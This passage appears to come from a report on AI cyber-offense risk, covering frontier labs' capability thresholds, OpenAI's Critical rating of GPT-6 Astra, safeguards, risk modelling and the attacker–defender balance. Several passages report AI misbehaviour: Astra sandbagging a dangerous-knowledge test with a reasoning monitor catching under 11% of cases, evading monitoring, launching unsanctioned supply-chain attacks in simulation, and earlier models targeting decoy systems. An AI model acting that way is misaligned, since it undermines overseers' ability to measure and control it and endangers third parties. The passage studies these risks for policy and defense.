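If AI raises the chance of success at the first stage from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall chance rises from 2% to 3.6%. If it instead raises the chance at the last stage from 0.2 to 0.6, the overall chance rises to 6%. An evaluator who tested each stage separately would see the same gain of 40 percentage points in both cases, although the gain at the last stage helps the attacker much more. Help at a single stage can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/s, where s is the current chance of success at that stage. This limit is 2 for the first stage and 5 for the last.

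The bottleneck looks different when it comes to cost. Every attacker pays for the first stage, but only half go on to the second, a fifth to the third and a tenth to the last. The average attempt therefore costs

$2,000 + 0.5 × $2,000 + 0.2 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $5,000

The average attempt costs $5,000 and 2% of attempts succeed, so each success costs $250,000. If AI made the last stage 90% cheaper, the average attempt would cost $900 less. The same cut at the first stage would save $1,800, even though that stage costs a fifth as much to carry out, because every attempt goes through it and few reach the last stage.

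If AI made all four stages 90% cheaper, an attempt would cost $500, and criminals could make ten times as many attempts with the same money. The table compares this with the gains in skill, starting from 1,000 attempts a year.

| Effect of AI | Chance per attempt | Attempts per year | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| First stage raised to 0.9 | 3.6% | 1,000 | 36 |
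| Last stage raised to 0.6 | 6% | 1,000 | 60 |
| Both stages raised | 10.8% | 1,000 | 108 |
| All stages 90% cheaper, none easier | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |

Here, cheaper attempts cause more break-ins than the two gains in skill combined. Ten times as many attackers with the same skill as before would have the same effect.

Total harm may grow more slowly than the number of attacks. If each successful attack costs $250,000, criminals who want a profit attack only companies from which they expect to gain more than that. At $25,000, smaller companies become worth attacking too. If the original 20 victims lose $1 million each and the 180 new ones lose $100,000 each, the number of victims grows tenfold, but total losses not quite double, from $20 million to $38 million.

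The example assumes that criminals spend everything they save on further attacks and that defenders don't react. Neither assumption is certain, and no hacking test can show whether either is true. Tests can help estimate the chance of success and the cost of a stage, but not how many people would take up crime if it became cheaper.

### Capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold that developers can use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A compute threshold, based on the computing power used in training, is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about, but a company needs an estimate like the one above to apply it. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model would help someone cause a specified harmful event. Capability thresholds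 are the most common, because capability is easier to test than risk and more closely related to it than computing power is.

The forum's report of February 2026 lists the cyber thresholds that six companies had in January. The table paraphrases some of them.

| Company and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove the obstacles to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
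| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automate a complete break-in at a large company that follows best security practice |
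| Microsoft, Critical | Help low-skilled people find and exploit major flaws, or let well-resourced experts use new strategies against hardened targets |

OpenAI's and Meta's definitions describe what the model does, so an evaluator can give an agent a task that fits the description and see whether it succeeds. Google DeepMind's definition refers to expected harm, even though the forum classes it as a capability threshold. To apply it, the company also has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and what damage they would do.

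All of these definitions leave room for judgment. The forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on how much help is "significant" or on what counts as state-of-the-art security. Two careful companies could therefore test the same model, get the same results and rate it differently. Most of the thresholds also concern attackers with limited expertise, although the forum notes that states and other well-resourced groups may be able to do the greatest harm.

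Microsoft and OpenAI both have a risk level called Critical, but they define it differently. In RAND's follow-up tests, anyone who could install Claude Code could have it carry out complete attacks. That might meet Microsoft's definition, depending on which flaws count as major, but it would not meet OpenAI's, because the targets were passive systems with known ways in.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the company Reflection published with its first open-weight model, defines Critical relative to what open-weight models already allow. This is reasonable because another model adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally capable one. But under such a definition, a model can stop being Critical merely because someone else has released a stronger one. If every developer reasons this way, attackers' capabilities can grow a great deal through many releases that each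 add a little, none of which is Critical when it comes out.

*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, complains about the resulting confusion. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, while Anthropic put a Mythos model from the same week in a lower risk category of its own framework, even though the two models did about equally well on the benchmarks they shared. The post suggests that a Critical rating also serves as advertising. That may be true, but the rating also committed OpenAI to expensive safeguards and a delay.

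### OpenAI's first Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It did the same with all three GPT-5.6 models in July, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that new test results had left OpenAI unable to rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. OpenAI immediately began to tighten security and paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

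OpenAI therefore started to treat the model as dangerous more than three weeks before it was convinced of the danger. This is sensible if underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, because the model is poorly protected while its developer waits for proof.

OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either exploit zero-days in many hardened systems by itself or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI's summary of the rating closely follows the first criterion. The most direct evidence that Astra meets that criterion is its success against a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel in tests by the company's own experts. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is much weaker evidence, since the model may have remembered some of the old flaws in the benchmark.

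Some parts of the definition are harder to match to the evidence. It requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes only these two expert-led successes in any detail. Irregular also reports several zero-days in widely used products, including one in a database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

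The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention. OpenAI's experts gave Astra no hacking advice, but told it to adapt its first browser exploit to the official release. A criminal could give the same instruction, so it hardly weakens the result.

OpenAI had less evidence for the second half of the definition in September. The closest evidence came from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long, multi-stage attacks. Astra solved nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, the Astra models solved Zero Energy, which AISI took as further support for the rating. That result bears directly on the second half because the models had only a general goal and a hardened target, although nobody was watching the target. But AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result supports the rating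 of Astra's ability, not OpenAI's judgment that the released product was safe.

OpenAI did not show that Astra could break into many hardened systems, but a High rating would have been harder to justify than the rating it gave. A model that can take over an up-to-date browser and a hardened kernel using zero-days it found itself does more than automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

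OpenAI's Sol models, a lower-cost alternative to Astra, soon reached the Critical level too. On September 22, the company rated GPT-6 Sol as High. Eight weeks later, on November 17, it published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet the Critical threshold.

### What the rating led to

A Critical rating describes what a model can do before safeguards and does not rule out a release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, both during development and after release. OpenAI planned for misuse of Astra and for harmful actions it takes on its own. The company's worst-case scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial institutions that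 costs billions of dollars.

During development, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of Astra, isolated its test environments and had automated monitors read the model's reasoning and actions. These monitors can alert staff, who can stop the work. The break-in at Hugging Face had shown why these safeguards were necessary. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of it until a week after it happened. The company then paused certain training for two weeks and delayed a large training run for a future version of Astra until August 28.

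OpenAI also trained Astra to resist *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In a test with deliberately difficult jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51).

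The real odds should be lower, because the test covered only the model's own refusals. In the released product, separate filters check for dangerous content, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Only vetted users can use the most advanced hacking functions. Four outside firms tested the model together with these safeguards and found no jailbreak that OpenAI considered severe. OpenAI's own automated search found some jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. The GPT-6.2 models were then less resistant to jailbreaks, according to Mowshowitz, and OpenAI adjusted what those models refuse.

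Monitoring of released models also has limits. The monitor runs while the agent works, so the agent can do harm before the monitor stops it. For some requests from outside software, the monitor can send a warning but cannot pause the agent automatically.

Evidence on whether Astra would attack systems without permission is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed tempting decoy systems nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. But in September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. Astra's behavior may depend on the kind of situation. It may also have recognized some of the tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not prove reliability.

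### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI has not named the browser or operating system that Astra broke into, or described their exact configurations. It has good reason, since many machines may still have the flaws, but outsiders have to take the company's word that the targets were hardened. OpenAI could have published hashes of its technical reports, as Anthropic did for some of Mythos Preview's findings.

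The full safeguards report is also private. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used it in making its recommendation, and the company's leadership used it in deciding to release the model. The public summary lists the scenarios OpenAI considered but gives no estimate of how likely they are, with or without the safeguards. Readers can therefore check much of the reasoning behind the Critical rating, but little of the reasoning behind the conclusion that the remaining risk was acceptable.

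AISI's testing before the release filled only part of this gap. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not have enough time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. Those tests mattered most here because hacking requires a model to work as an agent.

Another of OpenAI's findings makes it harder to trust low ratings. The company told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Critical rating is unaffected, because a model cannot produce a working exploit by underperforming. But if a later model scores below a threshold, its developer will need other evidence that the score reflects the model's full ability. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when instructed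 to, but doesn't show whether it would do so without instruction.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Some researchers want to replace ratings with explicit estimates of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in late 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI built nine risk models for different kinds of attack. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm per successful attack.

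SaferAI asked experts how these figures would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a benchmark that assigns monetary values to real flaws. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see each other's answers and then revise their own. Language models acting as simulated experts supplied further estimates. SaferAI then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and calculated the result each time. This produced a range of possible harm with AI, which can be compared with the range without it.

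A risk model can also account for stages that are hard or easy for the same reason. Suppose an attack has four stages and half of all targets are poorly defended. Attackers get through each stage 80% of the time at poorly defended targets and 20% of the time at the others. Their overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴, or about 21%. Multiplying the average chance for each stage, 50%, gives only about 6%, because it ignores that an attacker who gets through the first stage has probably found a weak target. A *Bayesian network* can model this connection between stages. It is a diagram of variables, such as "poorly defended" and "gets a foothold", with arrows showing which variables influence which and a probability for each combination. When an analyst learns a fact, such as that the target has a security team, a program can update the other probabilities.

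The arithmetic in these methods is reliable, but many of the inputs are guesses. The weakest step is probably converting a benchmark score into an attacker's chance of success. Solving 60% of a benchmark's tasks doesn't mean an agent would get through 60% of companies' defenses, and nobody has enough data on real attacks to say what the right figure is. Using language models to simulate experts doesn't solve this, because the models learn from much the same texts and may well make the same mistakes.

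Errors also multiply. Suppose each of the four main figures could be half or double the best guess. If the errors are independent, the final estimate could be off by a factor of about 4 in either direction, so a best estimate of $20 million in losses means somewhere between $5 million and $80 million. If the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about all four figures, the estimate could be off by a factor of 16.

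A saturated benchmark also can't show which of two top-scoring models is more dangerous. Mythos Preview had already scored 100% on Cybench in April 2026. A risk model that relies on that score would rate GPT-6.2 Astra as equally dangerous, although Astra is much better at breaking into networks. SaferAI would need new estimates from its experts for every harder benchmark that replaces an old one.

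Comparisons are more trustworthy than totals because some errors cancel out. In the four-stage example, raising the last stage to 0.6 increased the number of successful attacks from 20 to 60. If criminals make 3,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, the figures become 60 and 180, but the number still triples. A developer can therefore use a rough model to choose between safeguards even with little confidence in the total. For instance, if AI had made every stage ten times cheaper, a safeguard that restored the old cost of the first stage would prevent about 78% of the successful attacks, and one that did the same for the last stage would prevent about 64%. These percentages don't depend on the total.

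## Does the same ability help defenders as much as attackers?

An estimate of the harm a model adds should subtract the harm it prevents, because defenders can use the model too. Hacking ability is dual-use, since an agent looking for a flaw reads the same code and runs the same experiments whether its user wants to repair the software or break into it.

Once someone has found a flaw, attackers and defenders have different work to do. An attacker needs a working exploit and one machine that still has the flaw. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a *patch* (a change to the code that removes it), check that the patch breaks nothing else and distribute it. Then every user has to install it. Suppose a company has 500 machines and each independently has a 99% chance of having the patch. The chance that at least one machine lacks it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

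Defenders have advantages too. One patch protects every machine that installs it, even against attackers nobody knows about, and a software maker can search new code for flaws before anyone runs it.

### Fuzzing and Metasploit

Security researchers argued about dual-use tools long before language models. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random input crashed or hung roughly a quarter to a third of the common Unix programs they tried. This technique became known as fuzzing. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones crash the target. Attackers can fuzz software as easily as its makers can, but makers can do it before each release. Since 2016, Google has also run a free service that continuously fuzzes important open-source projects. Flaws that a fuzzer finds easily are less likely to survive in software that is regularly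 fuzzed, so an attacker gains less from running the same fuzzer.

Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, was more controversial because it packages working exploits that people can run without understanding them. Critics said it armed unskilled attackers. Supporters replied that criminals already had exploits, and that defenders needed a way to prove a flaw was serious and check that a patch worked. Both sides were partly right, since penetration testers use Metasploit routinely and criminals have used it too.

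Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *BountyBench* that publishing their test of hacking agents adds little risk beyond what others have already released, and that regulators need the evidence. The first argument worked fairly well for Metasploit, because its exploits are mostly for publicly known flaws that defenders can usually patch. It is weaker for a model that finds zero-days, because no patch exists yet.

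### Finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

BountyBench tests attack and defense on the same software. It uses 25 real systems and 40 flaws in them for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In the first task, the agent must find a flaw without being told about it and prove it with an exploit. In the second, it gets a report on a specific flaw and must exploit it. In the third, it gets a description of the flaw and must patch it. The agents had up to three attempts at each task.

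| Model and scaffold | Find | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3 in a custom scaffold | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a custom scaffold | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

In the two commercial coding tools, the models were much better at patching than at exploiting. In the custom scaffold, which only let them type commands, they were slightly better at exploiting. Whether a model seems to favor defense therefore depends partly on the software around it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for editing code help with patches but not with exploits. Refusals may also have lowered o3's exploit score in Codex, where it declined 14% of the time, but Claude Code never refused and was also much better at patching.

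The patch scores are also easier to earn than the exploit scores, because an exploit passes only if it works. A patch passes if the program still runs correctly in the evaluators' tests and one known exploit no longer works. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch may leave part of the flaw in place or break something the tests don't cover.

The rewards people had earned for finding these flaws roughly indicate what the work is worth. The best agent at finding flaws found $3,720 worth, while the best at patching fixed $14,422 worth. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents what type of weakness to look for, the total value of the flaws found by all eight agents rose from $9,700 to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such types, so any attacker or defender with enough money could run an agent once for each.

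These results date from spring 2025, when finding flaws was the hardest of the three tasks. The final of the AI Cyber Challenge that August showed how quickly this was changing. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had seven teams build systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average.

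The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, but patched them less consistently. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists patches for 11 of the 12 in Java programs, but for none of the six in C programs. Much of the internet's basic software is written in C.

DARPA's widely quoted figure of $152 is too low for the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. It is the average cost of one successful task, which could be demonstrating a flaw, patching it or assessing a bug report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one of them patched. A single team would have spent less.

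The teams then turned to software in everyday use, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Although the systems are free to download, Theori, the company that came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't see how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission.

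### HAWK: a flaw found before anyone used the design

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that its AI had found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was not yet in use. A digital signature scheme is a mathematical method that lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was one of nine candidates left in a NIST contest for signatures that can withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

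Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognize a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, after someone has disguised it. Van Gent and Pulles had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make this much easier, and the model found one.

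The attack halves the size of the hardest mathematical problem an attacker has to solve. Breaking a small version of HAWK, which the designers had published as a target for researchers, was expected to take about 2⁶⁴ steps. It now takes about 2³⁸, some 67 million times fewer, and the attack runs in under four hours on one large server. For the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which would still take a computer performing a billion billion steps a second about ten million years.

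HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the size of the keys, but that would have made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they withdrew it on July 29, a day after Anthropic published the attack. They had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic sent it to them.

No product used HAWK, so defenders could skip patching, the slowest part of their work, and an attacker who found the same weakness would have had nothing to attack. If HAWK had been widely used, attackers still couldn't have forged signatures right away, because the full-size versions remain impractical to break. But manufacturers would have had to move every phone, server and industrial controller that used it to larger keys or another scheme. That could take years, and some devices can't be updated at all.

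A more complete break of a signature scheme in use would have been far worse. Computers use digital signatures to check that software updates are genuine, so an attacker who could forge signatures could pass off malicious code as an update. An attacker who found the break first would also have had strong reason to keep it secret.

Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses in cryptographic schemes, because the world is now choosing new ones to replace the old. This is convincing for candidates like HAWK, but AI can also search for weaknesses in older schemes already in use. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model breaks one of those, and has no answer yet.

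The case also shows how short one side's lead may be. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a person reached similar results later the same week. Van Gent believes he and Pulles had been only one modest step away.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI both give selected defenders stronger hacking ability than the public gets. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organizations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries and fields such as power, water and healthcare. The new organizations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others depend on, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

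OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers. Morris reports in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorized security work, and Red offers specialized models for riskier research, including writing exploits. Companies and security professionals can apply. OpenAI also works through security vendors, whose products reach organizations that would never apply themselves. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support over six months.

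In the first month of Glasswing, partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Outsiders can't tell how many of these the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, so only Anthropic's reports to open-source projects can be checked. Maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of those by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, compared with Anthropic's 629. It appears to include only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list.

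Companies repairing their own code have been much faster. Anthropic's business customers used its scanning tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release, even though the tool ran on a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says these companies were faster because they can change their code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. If so, many defenders would gain more from extra people to write and review patches than from access to a stronger model.

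The programs leave out most defenders. Anthropic writes that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing has only about 200 members. Woodward and Rogoyski are mainly concerned about countries without a leading AI developer, which may lack access to the best models because of cost or another government's decision. They compare these countries to organizations with little money and old systems. According to research they cite, such organizations face stronger attackers but can't use AI defenses. The US government restricted Anthropic's models in June and later exempted certain trusted partners, but other foreign users had to wait until July for the more widely used model.

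A head start is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and a comparable open-weight model arrived in about five months.

### The race to install a patch

Writing a patch is becoming a small part of the time it takes to fix a flaw. The systems in DARPA's contest needed 45 minutes to write one, while serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average. Most of the flaws it had reported were still unpatched, so the true average will be longer. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update.

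That secrecy protects users less than it used to. Open-source patches are public, so anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can now turn such clues into working exploits. Irregular had already seen an agent do this within five hours of a fix, four days before the fix reached users. Some users wait much longer because a project fixes a flaw in its main code but forgets to copy the fix into the versions people have installed. These omissions, which Bressers (2026) discusses in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find.

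Attackers were speeding up before capable AI agents existed. The security company Mandiant calculated that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. AI can't explain that drop, so any later drop may not be wholly due to AI either.

A simple model shows what matters in this race. If half of the remaining unpatched machines install the patch every H days, and attackers need T days to build an exploit, then

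share of machines still exposed when the exploit is ready = 2^(−T/H)

With H = 7 and T = 28, about 6% of machines are still exposed. If AI cuts T to one day and users patch no faster, the share rises to 91%. To get back to 6%, users would have to install patches 28 times as fast, with half of the remaining machines updating every six hours. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so the exposed share stays the same only if patching speeds up as much as attacks do.

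The people who write patches are already short of time. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of this work for JavaScript software. The OpenJS Foundation, which coordinates security reports for many of these projects, paused all of that coordination from September 17 to October 6 to let people rest. No emergency arose, but September was still its busiest month on record, with 34 published flaws.

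Known attacks on the flaws found by Anthropic's models are rare so far. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalog to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of the flaws. Perhaps defenders patched the others in time, or the others were of little use to criminals, or attackers exploited them and nobody noticed.

### Defense in the long run, offense until then?

Anthropic expects AI to favor defenders eventually, because developers will catch flaws before they release software, but it warns of a dangerous period before then, when people find flaws quickly and fix them slowly. Fuzzing is a precedent for the eventual advantage to defenders. AI has also already helped defenders act before attackers in some early cases. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database program built into many other products, that only attackers had known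 about. SQLite's developers patched the flaw before anyone could exploit it.

The long-run argument assumes that defenders can find nearly all the flaws that attackers can. Suppose a program has n serious flaws, an attacker can find a share a of them, and defenders have already fixed a share d. If the two searches are independent, then

flaws left for the attacker = n × a × (1 − d)

If an attacker finds 10% of 100 flaws and defenders have independently fixed 50%, the attacker has five unfixed flaws to exploit on average. If better AI raises these shares to 50% and 90%, the average is still five. Defenders would then have to fix 99% to bring it below one. They could fix fewer if both sides used the same model, because it would tend to lead them to the same flaws and defenders could run it first.

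The number of flaws also changes. People with little experience now use AI to write software, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this code is entering company systems. Each stronger model may find flaws that earlier models missed, even in code that defenders thoroughly checked. The dangerous period could then return with every major model release.

Zhuo and colleagues think AI agents favor attackers more fundamentally. Because each attempt costs little, criminals can go after obscure software that was never worth a skilled person's time, while defenders have to protect all of it. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build strong hacking agents, confine them to audited test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that only defend. The July 2026 incidents, in which test agents reached real companies, show that such confinement can fail.

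Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that there is a single balance between offense and defense. Drawing on the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, they argue that the balance depends on how much each organization must spend to attack or defend well. A large software company may become safer while a small hospital becomes easier to attack.

No existing test settles the question. BountyBench and the AI Cyber Challenge stop once a patch passes its checks, before anyone has installed it. A better test would give both sides the same model and budget, let the defenders start some weeks earlier, and apply their patches to a simulated population of machines at the rate real users install updates. It would measure the share of machines an attacker could still enter and compare that with a run in which neither side had AI. Varying the head start would show how much programs like Glasswing and Daybreak help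 defenders.

Researchers could test the long-run claim separately by having the same model search the same program year after year. If defenders are using up the flaws, each new one should take more computing to find. Firefox would be a good first test, because Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in it at once. If a later model found serious flaws in the repaired version with almost as little computing as in the old one, many flaws would still remain.

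## What follows when the threat level is judged wrongly?

Developers and governments have to decide how to treat a model before anyone knows how much harm it will do, so they will sometimes get it wrong. The best choice depends on how likely the threat is and how bad it would be to underestimate or overestimate it.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a model is a serious threat with probability p. M is the loss from missing the threat, and F is the loss from a false alarm.

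| | The threat is real | The threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions | 0 | F |
| No precautions | M | 0 |

The expected cost is p × M without precautions and (1 − p) × F with them. Precautions are cheaper on average when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed threat does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions are justified when the probability of a threat is above F / (F + 9F), or 10%, where F is the harm from a false alarm. When the probability is just above 10%, almost nine in ten precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary even though it was right to take them, so a false alarm doesn't show that someone decided badly.

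The table assumes that precautions work perfectly. Suppose instead that they cost C whether or not the threat is real, and that they prevent a share e of a loss L. They are then worth taking when

p > C / (e × L)

If the possible loss is ten times the cost of precautions, those that prevent the whole loss are worth taking when its probability is above 10%, and those that prevent half are worth taking above 20%. If restricting a model prevents only a tenth of the loss because attackers can easily switch to another, the restriction never saves more than it costs, whatever the probability.

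### Who pays for each mistake

A developer that overestimates a threat loses sales, delays its product and annoys customers whose harmless requests it blocks. If it underestimates the threat, most of the damage falls on strangers whose systems criminals break into, though the developer may face lawsuits and lose its reputation.

Overestimating and underestimating the threat can both harm defenders, but often not the same ones. A software company may lose access to a tool because of a false alarm, while a missed threat may lead to an attack that shuts down a hospital that never used the model.

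Governments are responsible for national security, but companies and their customers bear most of the burden of a restriction. An official may face an inquiry if criminals use a model the official allowed, but if a company overlooks a flaw because a model was withheld, hardly anyone will trace that to the official's decision.

The table uses invented shares to show how much this can matter when a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

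| Who decides | Share of F they bear | Share of M they bear | Acts when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all costs | all | all | 10% |
| Developer | all | one ninth | 50% |
| Government | one ninth | all | 1.2% |

Even if the government and the developer agreed that the threat was 20%, the government would want to restrict the model and the developer would want to release it.

### How past judgments turned out

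In December 2024, OpenAI rated its model o1 Low in cybersecurity, the lowest of the four levels it then used. The rating was probably right, since models of that time did badly on AISI's harder tests. Better elicitation might have shown somewhat more ability in o1, but hardly enough to call it a capable attacker.

OpenAI's Low rating of o1 was a poor guide to later models. In August 2025, OpenAI still placed o3 below High, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the same for an open-weight model that the company had retrained to simulate misuse. Six months later, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, and in September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, 21 months after rating o1 Low. The o1 rating never became false, because it applied only to o1, but anyone who took it as a judgment about AI in general would soon have been badly wrong.

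Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made broader forecasts in January 2024. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years. The NCSC also judged that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and no publicly known attack contradicts that.

The NCSC seems to have underestimated how much AI would help skilled attackers move from machine to machine inside a network. It expected AI to give them minimal help, and novices none, over the two years of its forecast. In September 2025, within that period, a state-sponsored group had Claude do this and most of its other tactical work. The forecast for novices held up better, since RAND's participants with chatbots almost never finished the harder attacks. But the agents that later completed those attacks ran on models from February 2026,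 the month after the forecast period ended.

In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to remain involved. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy without human help. The network had a setup error and nobody was monitoring it. No criminal or spy is publicly known to have done the same to a well-defended organization. The forecast underestimated what AI could do, but it may still prove right about real attacks.

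The NCSC's estimate may still have been reasonable. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, and events with that probability happen often. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely. By the 10% rule, an organization should already have been preparing. Reading "unlikely" as "no need to act" would have been the bigger mistake.

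Some judgments went out of date much faster. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC post of March 30, 2026, which reported that no public model had completed a simulated attack on a company network. In April, Mythos Preview completed one such simulation, The Last Ones, though only selected organizations could use the model.

Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI expected the Zero Energy range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". That expectation was wrong from the start. When GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in November, GPT-6 Astra, which also solved it, had already been on sale for two months. The mistake did little harm because AISI ran the test instead of relying on its expectation.

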